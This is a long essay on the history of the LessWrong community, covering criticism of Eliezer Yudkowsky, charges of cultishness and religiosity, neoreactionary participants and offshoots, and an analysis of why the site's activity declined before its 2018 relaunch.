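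At the institute's offices, Frank saw a college student ask Yudkowsky to sign a copy of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story with the words "I am who I am", which is close to what God tells Moses from the burning bush. Yudkowsky signed it. The student was probably joking. Under Hanson's post about *Zendegi*, readers of Overcoming Bias questioned whether Yudkowsky had earned his reputation. One thought Hanson's work was "blatantly superior", and another said that Yudkowsky had at least made a name for himself in Harry Potter fan fiction.

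Better evidence is how Yudkowsky treated a former user who had published a lot of criticism and later asked on LessWrong how to end the quarrel. According to RationalWiki's editors, Yudkowsky proposed that every post on the critic's blog carry a header stating that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is a decent and honest person with no ill intent", but only if the critic believed it. The editors point out that most of the posts did not mention Yudkowsky. Someone who thinks a critic has quoted him unfairly can reasonably ask for corrections, but this request was closer to asking the critic to vouch for his character.

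In essays from December 2007, Yudkowsky argued that any group with a cause tends to become cultish unless its members resist. Users discussed cultishness so often that search engines began to suggest "cult" as a related term for "Less Wrong". Some users then hid the word from search engines by writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.

RationalWiki's editors conceded that LessWrong users sometimes changed their minds in response to good arguments, which is rare elsewhere, and that the site had come to look less like a cult. The applause for Holden Karnofsky's criticism supports their view. Users were also free to leave the site at any time. But nobody could overrule Yudkowsky about what others were allowed to discuss, and in the Roko affair he deleted a post and banned discussion of its idea.

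### Old ideas under new names

RationalWiki says of the Sequences that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." Yudkowsky has largely accepted the first half, estimating that only 15 percent of the ideas were his own.

Yudkowsky's new names for old ideas made their earlier sources harder to see. In a 2008 essay on free will, he suggested calling his position "requiredism". RationalWiki's editors treat this as a new label for compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if physical laws determine everything they do. Yudkowsky meant something stronger, that making a choice requires a fairly orderly universe, because otherwise a person's reasons could not bring about the action. But R. E. Hobart had already defended this idea in a 1934 paper called "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It". A reader who knew only the word "requiredism"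 would have had trouble finding that paper or the seventy years of philosophical debate that followed it.

The second half of the verdict is too harsh. The decision theory that Yudkowsky and Wei Dai worked out on LessWrong led to a 2020 paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Many philosophers reject the theory, but they have to argue against it rather than simply dismiss it.

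A former organiser of LessWrong events in St Petersburg makes a more specific complaint in *extreme rationality still not that great*. It concerns the lesson Yudkowsky drew from the 2, 4, 6 puzzle, that people should not test only the cases they expect to fit their guess. But the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that testing such cases is often the better method.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases. The true rule fits 20 of them and your guess fits 20, with 10 cases in common. If you test a case that your guess says should fit, the chance of finding out that you are wrong is

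10 / 20 = 50 percent

If you test a case that your guess says should not fit, the chance is

10 / 980 ≈ 1 percent

The puzzle's true rule, any three increasing numbers, is so broad that it includes everything the usual guess allows. But most things people want to identify, such as a patient's disease, are specific and rare, so a reader who applied the puzzle's lesson everywhere would often waste effort.

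Some other mistakes in the Sequences have the opposite cause, which is that Yudkowsky trusted the academic literature too much. He wrote an essay on priming, the supposed power of a passing word or number to influence later behaviour, and researchers have since failed to replicate many of the famous experiments. The St Petersburg organiser also points out that psychologists still disagree about how much more people mind losing money than they enjoy gaining it. One recent analysis of many studies puts the ratio at about 1.96, and another at 1.31.

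The journalist John Horgan wrote in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky's writing showed "the arrogance of the autodidact", but that this was part of his charm.

### Did the methods make anyone more successful?

Yudkowsky taught that rationalists should win, meaning that good reasoning should produce results, and critics asked where those results were. Frank's roommate at the 2013 workshop, a Google scientist, liked everyone there but wondered, "If they were effective, rational people, would they be here?"

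Scott Alexander had raised the question from inside in April 2009, when LessWrong was only weeks old. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", he distinguished ordinary good sense from the further skill that people might gain by studying biases and probability theory. He could find no tendency for successful people to have made such a study. He guessed that the correlation between this further skill and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. Since the square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, a correlation of 0.1 would mean

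0.1² = 0.01

or 1 percent of the differences in how well people do. He suspected that weakness of will was a much bigger obstacle than bad reasoning.

Users who looked for counterexamples named the investors Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, who had been rich for decades before LessWrong existed. A fairer test of LessWrong's methods came in 2012, when Michael Vassar left the Singularity Institute to start MetaMed with Jaan Tallinn and $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff, some of whom had learned to argue on LessWrong, studied the medical literature for individual patients. Prices ranged from $25,000 for a review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personal study. Vassar told Harper's that the real purpose was to show that reason works, but the company closed in 2015 without having shown this. Most new companies fail, so the closure is weak evidence against the methods.

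For its 2015 longitudinal study, CFAR surveyed more than a hundred people before they attended one of its workshops and again about a year later. On average they reported somewhat greater satisfaction with life, more confidence in their ability to deal with problems and better working habits. But the study had no comparison group, and people often sign up for a course when they are unhappy, so some would have felt better a year later anyway. CFAR had also tried choosing participants at random, but on too small a scale to settle the question.

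The best evidence for the methods comes from outside the community. In forecasting tournaments that the US government funded from 2011, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock gave randomly chosen participants about an hour of training in probability and common biases. In each of four years, the trained forecasters were between 6 and 11 percent more accurate than the untrained ones. This is a real gain for an hour of training, but the forecasts were about world politics, and the results do not show that the training would improve anyone's career or marriage.

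The St Petersburg organiser had hoped for more. After reading the essays and attending a workshop in Moscow, the organiser tried to live by CFAR's exercises and started a course with a friend, but the course failed. Later, in psychotherapy, the organiser decided that many of the goals behind these efforts had been unhealthy, but admitted that blaming a group's ideology for personal problems is comforting.

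One reader replied that rationality is most useful for ambitious and confusing projects, for sudden disruptions such as the pandemic, and for being a good citizen, but not especially for being happy. Another LessWrong user suggested that this is because people have always wanted money and sex and have already found most of the easy ways to get them, so clear thinking has more to offer on questions that few people had a reason to study. This defence is sensible, but accepting it means giving up much of what the early site had hoped for. Success also becomes harder to check, because people may wait decades to learn who was right on unusual questions.

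### A narrow group and a hearing for reactionaries

The surveys show that LessWrong's readers were mostly young men who worked with computers. This matters on a site about bias because people with similar lives tend to overlook the same things, so they are poor at catching one another's mistakes. RationalWiki's editors argued that users who avoided party politics had treated Silicon Valley libertarianism as politically neutral. This criticism fits the early readers better than the later ones, who were less often libertarian.

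The more serious part of the charge concerns neoreactionaries, who think democracy has failed and would replace it with a monarch or a chief executive. Many of them also believe that some races are by nature less intelligent than others. Their best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years and debated Hanson in person in 2010. Michael Anissimov, who had been the Singularity Institute's media director, helped start a neoreactionary blog called *More Right*.

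In the 2013 survey, 40 of 1,636 respondents, or 2.4 percent, called themselves reactionaries. Yudkowsky rejected their politics and denied that *More Right* was an offshoot of LessWrong. That October, Alexander published a long rebuttal of neoreaction on his own blog. One user answered the claim that LessWrong had produced the movement by saying that both attracted the same type of contrarian and that a few people belonged to both. By 2016, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.9 percent, called themselves reactionaries.

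These figures show that neoreactionaries were never more than a small minority, but a few people can write a large share of the comments that others remember. The writer Andrew Hickey, quoted on RationalWiki, recalled enjoying the site until he noticed "this virulent racist who keeps talking about IQ" and the self-described pick-up artists. He left, and the surveys did not reach people like him who had left.

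LessWrong's habits probably made this worse. Users avoided discussing elections because they made people angry, but they could treat an argument for monarchy as theory, and a claim about race and intelligence as statistics if its author was polite. Staying calm in such a discussion is much easier for people whose own intelligence is not in question. The community's answer, that bad ideas should be refuted in the open, is respectable, and Alexander did refute them. But this took him tens of thousands of words, which the readers who had already left did not see.

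Much of the later argument on this subject concerns Slate Star Codex, the blog Alexander started in 2013. In 2021 *The New York Times* published a critical report on it. *The Framers and the Framed*, a reply on The Scholar's Stage, concluded that the newspaper had misrepresented the rationalists and greatly exaggerated their influence in Silicon Valley. Neither the report nor the reply provides much evidence about LessWrong in 2010.

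### Religion in technical dress

The comparison with religion is easy to make. Critics heard a story in which a godlike being would bring either paradise or the end of the world, and a small group who understood this were asking for donations.

Besides the insults, Carrico made an argument. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argued that disruptive technology already makes people feel helpless or greedy, and that talk of superintelligence and immortality stirs up these feelings and turns complicated decisions about technology into a drama of apocalypse and transcendence. When Anissimov asked how people could achieve such goals, Carrico replied in Amor Mundi's *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009) that they were not the sort of thing anyone achieves. His argument is a reasonable warning about how people think when they are excited,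 but it does not show that a dangerous machine is impossible.

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord (2011), of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that people who are sure the Singularity will happen believe it on faith. They started from the New Testament's definition of faith as being "certain of what we do not see". An event can be an object of such faith if it is both enormously important and still unseen, as the Singularity is. Believing in it without faith would require a proof or strong evidence, and in their view the believers had neither. They did not conclude that the Singularity will never happen.

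The argument works well against someone who gives a confident date, but less well against Yudkowsky, whose case for preparing required only that a disaster be reasonably likely. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down, but they can look up how often houses burn. Nobody had such a record for superintelligence, so a numerical estimate made a guess look more solid than it was. A German student whom Frank met at the workshop put the chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion at only about 30 percent, though part of his brain told him, "This is crazy talk".

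The science fiction writer Charles Stross traced transhumanism back to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Christian thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong user who had little sympathy for transhumanism still called this "guilt-by-association". The user was right, because a belief with religious origins can still be true.

Critics also tended to confuse Yudkowsky with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will merge with their machines around 2045. Horgan admitted that he had done so, and that it spoiled an interview in 2008. Maisonneuve (2010) reported that Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and that Kurzweil had no answer. Kurzweil promises salvation by an approximate date, whereas Yudkowsky thought the default outcome was disaster. Yudkowsky's view is hard to explain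 as wishful thinking, though many religions have predicted disaster too. LessWrong users admitted in *The Cult of Kurzweil* that quite a few believers in the Singularity were "cult material". One was more bothered by people who used the Singularity as an excuse not to save for retirement.

Egan had a better objection than the one in his novel. He thinks any creature that can reason abstractly can in principle understand anything any other mind can. His 1988 Amiga could have done every calculation his 2008 iMac could, given enough time and floppy disks, and he expects minds to be similar. If so, no machine will be as far above us as we are above ants. LessWrong users replied that the time needed matters, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person does a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and a person able to understand its plan eventually would still understand it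 too late.

The religion charge has lost force since then, because so many people with no connection to LessWrong now share the fear. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) complained about how successful Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark had been, with bestselling books and speeches at the United Nations. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in England that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. A website's private faith does not explain why scientists and governments are worried, though they could still be wrong.

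RationalWiki's separate article *Roko's basilisk* opens with the investor Marc Andreessen saying that the smartest people he knows who work on AI consider the fear lunacy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who worked on AI for decades, do not consider it lunacy. Andreessen has since faced the same charge. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* counted 113 uses of "we believe" in his manifesto in favour of faster technology and compared the manifesto to a creed.

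### What the mockery did

Some of the mockery contained no argument. mathbabe's *singularity institute and google what are their plans* (2013) declined to call the institute a cult, saying that Luke Muehlhauser made the case better by titling an article "So You Want to Save the World". In the same post, the blogger said the institute had close ties to Google's founders and cited a 2010 newspaper report on its opening. The institute had opened in 2000, and the blogger had apparently confused it with Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found.

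A writer for The New Atlantis who was also critical of transhumanism found Carrico's tone unhelpful. The writer thought that comparing transhumanists to a cult was mostly wrong, and that repeating the phrase "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound as insular as they were.

The *New York Observer* report caused more anxiety. In it, Nitasha Tiku described the New York group's parties and love lives as well as its ideas, and suggested that the name "rationalists" made the group harder to dismiss as a doomsday cult. In *article about lw faith hope and singularity*, one LessWrong user complained that Tiku had come to a private party without saying she was a reporter. Others were relieved. One thought the group had come across as "risqué" when it could have been "nutjob", and another pointed out that almost nothing in the piece was false. Members from Toronto, London and Edinburgh said the report did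 not describe their groups.

Some users blamed Yudkowsky, who had mentioned his several girlfriends in the author's notes to his Harry Potter story. They argued that a man who asks for donations to save the world should not put donors off needlessly. Others preferred a leader who did not tailor every remark to people who might be useful. The site's staff removed the link to the article to avoid rewarding what they considered trolling, and the user who had posted it later put it back in a form that search engines ignore. At least one newcomer had already joined LessWrong because of the article.

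The Roko affair did more lasting damage. In June 2014 a MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, said that some LessWrong users were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI could not copy and torture them. A month later *Slate* ran an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". RationalWiki's editors described Roko's idea as an argument used to make people donate, and other outlets repeated this. Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute objected that nobody had given an example of anyone using it that way.

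*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (Freethought Blogs, 2020) is careful enough to doubt that LessWrong took the idea seriously, but even it recommends RationalWiki as "the definitive source". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a later essay that relies on *Slate*, admits that some people who fear AI reject every version of the argument, then uses the story to characterise them anyway. Few LessWrong users seem to have believed Roko's post, but it became standard evidence of the whole community's views, partly because of Yudkowsky's ban.

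No one has measured how many researchers avoided AI safety because of its association with LessWrong, though some surely did. But in August 2014, a month after the *Slate* article, Elon Musk read Bostrom's new book on superintelligence and warned his followers about the subject. Once people with other credentials took it up, the subject could escape the ridicule more easily than the site could.

### Books, reporters and violent offshoots

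Writers who spent time with the rationalists have often been kinder. The science journalist Tom Chivers interviewed many of them for *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the book a triumph in *Book Review*, though he was already a friend of the community.

Egan has not softened his criticism. His later story "Death and the Gorgon" satirises effective altruism, which had barely begun when *Zendegi* came out. The story depicts a charity movement that ignores climate change because its members do not expect it to end humanity. A rationalist who reviewed the story in *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* did not call the portrait fair, but admitted that it had some basis in reality.

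In 2025 many reporters wrote about the Zizians, the group around Ziz LaSota, which investigators suspect of involvement in several killings. LaSota had read and commented on LessWrong, but the group formed in the Bay Area later in the 2010s and fell out with the main rationalist organisations. LessWrong and several meetups eventually banned its members. The killings are therefore weak evidence about the site's early years.

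One belief behind the group does go back to that time, namely that AI will bring either utopia or everyone's death. According to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*, Anna Salamon of CFAR said this belief was "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Yudkowsky had been presenting the future in much this way since before LessWrong opened. Most people who accept the belief live quietly, but someone who thinks everything is at stake can justify almost anything, and Yudkowsky wrote several essays in 2008 warning readers against doing so.

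Leverage Research is closer to the period this report covers. Its founder, Geoff Anders, taught a class at the workshop Frank attended. He had his own theory of psychology and a plan of nearly 300 steps that ended in "an optimal world". He slept three hours a night and took three short naps, which he said let him work 105 hours a week. In 2021 a former member published an account of lasting psychological harm from her years there. Leverage was never part of LessWrong, but some of its recruits came from the same community.

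Other criticism from 2025 is about the present-day movement. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker repeated the criticism that the movement is like a religion, but aimed it mainly at technology billionaires. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told *The New York Times* that the movement's money and influence made it close enough to a cult. LessWrong had little of either in 2010.

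That year Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, dealt more directly with the early site in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* on why rationalists had produced several cult-like groups. Brennan argued that the Sequences seem to promise an art of thinking that will make people brilliant, successful and able to shape humanity's future. No such art exists, and some of the readers who came looking for it were easily exploited by anyone who claimed to have it.

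## Why activity on the site declined

More people answered LessWrong's survey in 2013 than in any earlier year, yet users were already discussing the site's decline. Posting, traffic and the number of good writers had started to fall at different times, so people who looked at different figures disagreed about how serious the decline was.

### What fell, and when

The number of posts in the Discussion area fell first. In 2014 a user charted the posts with data that another user, Alexandros, had collected. Monthly posts had been falling since 2011, though less clearly in the latest year. The total karma readers gave them each month had also fallen, but the average score per post had hardly changed. The user guessed that fewer people were visiting. Someone with access to the traffic figures replied that traffic had fallen by perhaps 15 percent since its 2012 peak, much less steeply than posting.

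The charts leave out every post with a score of zero or less, so if voters became harsher, the charts could show fewer posts even if people wrote just as many. Suppose people write 100 posts in a month, of which 90 score 10 points and 10 score −5. Three years later they again write 100, but now 60 score 10 and 40 score −5. The charts would show a fall from 90 posts to 60, with an average score of 10 both times, although the average for all posts would have dropped from 8.5 to 4.

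The charts also leave out Main and the comments. *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex* (2015) argued that users were posting less and in less visible places, so that something the editors would have featured in Main six years earlier now went into an open thread. Some of what would once have been Discussion posts probably appeared as comments instead.

Traffic held up much better. LessWrong's own history gives the peak as "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which must be too low, since the site averaged about 18,000 a day from 2009 to the start of 2017. Outsiders had trouble checking traffic figures after November 2013, when the site removed its public traffic counter. In *LessWrong web traffic data?*, a reader asked who held the Google figures that had replaced the counter.

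Some of those figures appeared in the comments on Vaniver's *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), an essay on whether to repair the site or close it. From 1 January to 3 December 2015, LessWrong had 2,597,800 sessions (single visits), or 7,708 a day. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* gives 19.7 million sessions for the whole period, or about 6,900 a day. That average includes the early years, when the site was small, but it is still surprising that a site people were calling dead had above-average traffic in 2015.

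Most of these visits had little to do with the community. Only about 23 percent began on the front page or one of the main lists of posts. The next most common starting points were an old post asking whether readers had high-functioning Asperger's syndrome and a post with only 4 points about the pass marks for American school exams. People who came from a search engine and then left kept the traffic up without taking part.

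The loss of writers was easier to see. According to LessWrong's history, many core members stopped posting around 2013. Vaniver quoted a user who had found that only seven people had earned more than 100 karma in the past 30 days. He also quoted Scott Alexander, who had written on Tumblr that, with a few exceptions, those who remained were "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a place its founders had abandoned.

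### Eight explanations and their dates

Users proposed many causes, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | When the decline should begin | Who should leave first |
|---|---|---|
| The Sequences ended | 2009 | Readers who came for Yudkowsky |
| Heavy-handed moderation | Summer 2010 | Authors who had clashed with Yudkowsky |
| Social life moved offline | 2010 to 2013 | Readers in New York and Berkeley |
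| Harsher comments, higher standards | Gradually, as the site grew | New or unconfident authors |
| Jobs at MIRI, CFAR and MetaMed | Late 2011 to 2014 | The best-known writers |
| Personal blogs | February 2013 | Writers with a following |
| Too narrow a topic | Once writers had covered it | People with wide interests |
| Neglected software | Slowly, at no clear date | Newcomers and volunteers |

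The end of the Sequences and the Roko ban both came before the site's fastest growth, so neither can have started a general decline. They may still have done some harm. One regular author later said he had mostly left, in part because Yudkowsky had removed or downgraded his posts, in his view without considering them carefully. The Sequences also left later writers with less to add. Vaniver suggested that by 2012 people had said most of what they then had to say about rationality, and that it was unclear what should come next.

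### Comments and standards

As an explanation, harsher comments best fit the early fall in posting. Users had complained about them since 2011, when the site was still growing. Commenters often complained that a new post belonged somewhere less prominent, and other authors learned from this to post in less prominent places or not at all. In the comments on *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, one user described starting a post and thinking of so many possible criticisms within an hour that they saved the draft and never went back to it.

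Writers could feel they had failed even when a post scored well. One user's essay in Main, "How to Enjoy Being Wrong", got a clearly positive score, but almost all the direct replies were neutral or negative, and the user felt as though they had done something wrong. Rereading the page years later, they decided the post had gone reasonably well and should have encouraged them to write more.

Some people complained instead that the quality had fallen. In a comment on Vaniver's essay, a user who had long been one of the ten highest-scoring contributors said he had left for this reason, and proposed that a small group of editors choose one excellent post a week. Another user replied that demands for rigour and fully developed ideas had driven good authors away. Both could be right, because the authors put off by criticism are often the careful ones, which leaves the site with people who do not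 mind it. The charts from 2014 cannot settle this because they leave out the posts that readers liked least.

Vaniver agreed that unpleasantness was "a huge reason why people left", but thought the remedy was routine and gave it little space in the essay.

### Jobs and blogs

In a comment on Anna Salamon's *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Sarah Constantin blamed the decline mainly on people leaving for new projects. Yudkowsky had left to do research full-time at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Salamon to run CFAR, and Constantin to work at MetaMed. Muehlhauser and Soares also fit this pattern. Each wrote a great deal for the site, then stopped posting regularly some time after the institute hired him.

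The dates of these jobs fit the loss of well-known writers between 2012 and 2014. They fit the fall in Discussion posts less well, because that fall began in 2011, before CFAR and MetaMed existed. One user also asked why others had not taken the place of the leading writers who left, as might be expected.

One possible answer is that people often write to answer one another. Suppose that a posts a month come from people with something new to say, and that each post prompts m further posts on average. Then

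total posts = a / (1 − m)

If a is 50 and m is 0.5, there are 100 posts a month. If leading writers leave and a falls to 40, the total falls to 80. If harsher comments instead reduce m to 0.4, the total falls to 83. If both happen, the total falls to 67. These invented numbers illustrate why two moderate losses together could seriously reduce activity, and why the people who remained did not fill the gap.

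Alexander opened Slate Star Codex on 12 February 2013, after LessWrong's decline had begun, and the blog made a recovery much harder. He could write there about politics, which LessWrong's users avoided, and one user recalled Alexander giving this as a reason for starting the blog. Vaniver thought outsiders also found it safer to link to one man's blog than to LessWrong. By 2015 each new post on Slate Star Codex drew hundreds of comments. The comments had no voting, and several readers found them almost impossible to follow, but they kept going back for Alexander's essays.

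The blog was probably an effect of the decline as well as a cause, since a writer who enjoys a site has less reason to leave it. Not everyone in what people now called the diaspora had come from LessWrong. One user listed nine notable writers in it and thought only three had first found an audience on the site.

### Facebook, Tumblr and the living room

Other conversations moved to Facebook and Tumblr. One regular Facebook user said that people there could post anything from an odd thought to a long essay without polishing it, that the replies were friendlier, and that authors could block anyone who annoyed them. But most of the discussions did not show up in search engines, and some LessWrong users refused to join Facebook at all. On Tumblr, readers who were not taking part in an argument could hardly follow it.

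The leading writers moved to sites that were often worse for long discussions, which counts against neglected software as a main cause of the decline. But the software did make LessWrong hard to repair. It had barely changed for years, and volunteers did not know who would decide whether to accept their work. One programmer wanted to let administrators see who had voted on a comment. After reading the code for four to six hours, he estimated that this small change would take another 10 to 15 hours, and gave up.

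Moderators had few tools. They could delete comments and ban accounts, but they could not reverse the votes of someone who kept opening new accounts to vote down people he disliked. One former moderator estimated that such a user needed about ten seconds to replace a banned account. The downvoting probably drove people away, but not until about 2014.

Members who lived near each other often found it easier to talk in person than to post online. Alicorn, a well-known early contributor, commented on Vaniver's essay that she could raise an idea at a party "or when my roommates come downstairs", without having to write it up and let strangers judge whether it was in the right section. If this was a major cause of the decline, users in Berkeley and New York should have stopped posting before users in places with no local group. Nobody seems to have checked, though the comparison would have been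 fairly simple.

Local groups also stopped using the site to organise. Vaniver's group in Austin, Texas, relied on its own mailing list because many members rarely looked at LessWrong. He noticed that the site's map listed a meetup in Brussels among the five closest to him.

The limits on what people could discuss had existed since 2009, so they cannot by themselves explain a change that began in 2011. They mattered more once writers had covered the basic lessons of the Sequences and wanted to move on. Users disagreed, for instance, about whether effective altruism belonged on the site. Anyone who wrote an essay on it had to guess whether to post it in Main, Discussion or an open thread, or could publish it elsewhere.

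Main had also stopped working as a place for the best essays. In 2015 the list of new Discussion posts had 378,000 unique views, against 71,000 for the list of promoted posts and 26,000 for the list of everything in Main. An author whose post in Main was not promoted risked ten times as much karma as in Discussion for perhaps a fifteenth of the audience.

### Could everyone come back at once?

Before writing his essay, Vaniver asked many of the prominent authors who had left whether they would return together. Everyone who answered was sorry that the site had faded and interested in coming back, and many had something they could prepare. This suggests that part of the problem was coordination. Good writers and good readers each wanted to be where the other group was, so no one gained much by returning alone.

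But people who no longer cared had little reason to answer Vaniver, and those who did answer could easily express interest in a return that depended on others. Vaniver leaned heavily towards closing LessWrong to new posts, keeping the archive and sending readers to the diaspora. Most commenters wanted it kept open. One wrote that a dead website would have suggested a dead philosophy, and that they might then never have read the Sequences, attended a CFAR workshop or started a local group. Soares, by then MIRI's director, said he had the power to approve changes and asked Vaniver to draw up a plan.

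A year later, Salamon made a stronger case for a return. She thought people had to think about AI safety together and build on one another's work. For this they needed a shared vocabulary, a set of essays they could assume everyone knew, and a place where an author had to answer a good objection or lose credibility. LessWrong had once provided these, and nowhere else did now. She wrote that in a gathering of five members, nobody could still count on all of them having read a particular post.

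Some arithmetic shows how quickly this common ground disappears. If each person has read an essay with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all five have read it is

p^5

which is 77 percent when p is 0.95 but only 33 percent when p is 0.8. An essay that most people have read may still be useless as a starting point, because someone usually has to explain it again.

One commenter replied that good articles still spread, citing a recent essay on the social uses of beliefs. Salamon answered that she was less worried about whether ideas spread than about whether anyone could point out an error and expect the author to respond. Another user had a friend with a book that might interest rationalists. The friend could no longer reach them by posting on LessWrong, and without a contact in the community would hardly have known where to start.

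Hanson doubted that rationalists should concentrate on reading each other. He saw no strong evidence that they were so much wiser than everyone else, and suspected ordinary bias in favour of their own group. Someone replied that economists mostly cite other economists without ruining economics. The reply has some force, but economists also have data and rival departments to correct them. Salamon's argument is strongest for a subject like AI safety, where few other people were working through the same arguments in 2016.

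Salamon's appeal brought back several former writers and led to a week or two of lively discussion before the excitement faded.

### Was the scattering a success?

Vaniver compared LessWrong to a booster rocket, which lifts its payload and then falls away. MIRI had donors and a research team, so Yudkowsky no longer had to write essays to win support. Others said that people naturally spend less time arguing online once they learn to reach their goals. The diaspora also included interesting writers whom LessWrong's habits had put off.

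This explains well why many people left, often to their own benefit and that of their projects, but it doesn't explain well why so few replaced them. The site could survive the loss of experienced members, but it needed new ones and somebody to teach them. Constantin made a related point in the comments on Salamon's post. She thought that when the most capable members talk only to one another, younger ones lose their role models and the community eventually dies.

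The archive still attracted newcomers. In a 2017 survey of how effective altruists had first heard of the movement, LessWrong came second, after personal contact, and Slate Star Codex came fourth.

### Where the discussion of AI went

Technical work on AI safety moved partly to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in 2015 for mathematical research. Less technical discussion was spread across the EA Forum, Facebook, personal blogs, chat channels and a closed CFAR mailing list. Stuart Armstrong was one of the few researchers who still posted regularly on LessWrong.

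This left little room for discussions that fell in between. One user wanted to discuss how to improve on a 2012 proposal for applying machine learning to Friendly AI but knew of no suitable place. The user had hoped MIRI's forum would serve, but it had not. Ten years earlier, someone with the same interest could have posted to SL4, and in 2010 to LessWrong.

Another user thought the site had never done this job properly. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The user complained that LessWrong should have been the place to develop and criticise this idea, but that Yudkowsky had discouraged it. The user called the site "a fundraiser for a cause that it wanted not to discuss". That charge is too strong, given the long public arguments about decision theory and Karnofsky's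 critique, but it is a reason not to exaggerate how open the discussion had been before it scattered.

Private conversation helps research because people can try out half-formed ideas without defending every sentence. One commenter on Salamon's post thought that small groups had always produced most of the new ideas, which LessWrong then helped to spread. The disadvantages fell mainly on outsiders. Christiano and Soares had shown what they could do by posting in public, but a student in 2015 could not join a conversation in a Berkeley house or learn which objections the people there had already answered.

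AI risk gained funding, expertise and respectability as a subject while LessWrong, the main public forum for discussing it, declined. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the Puerto Rico conference followed in January 2015, and professors who would never have posted on LessWrong began to discuss AI risk under their own names.

In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong and rebuilt it on new software, with full-time developers for the first time. The new version moved to the old address in March 2018. Activity then recovered, according to LessWrong's own account. *Data Analysis of LW* (2019) found more new users reading and voting each month than ever before, though fewer new users commented. The site was still in use in May 2026, when a commenter linked to Vaniver's essay on whether to close it.
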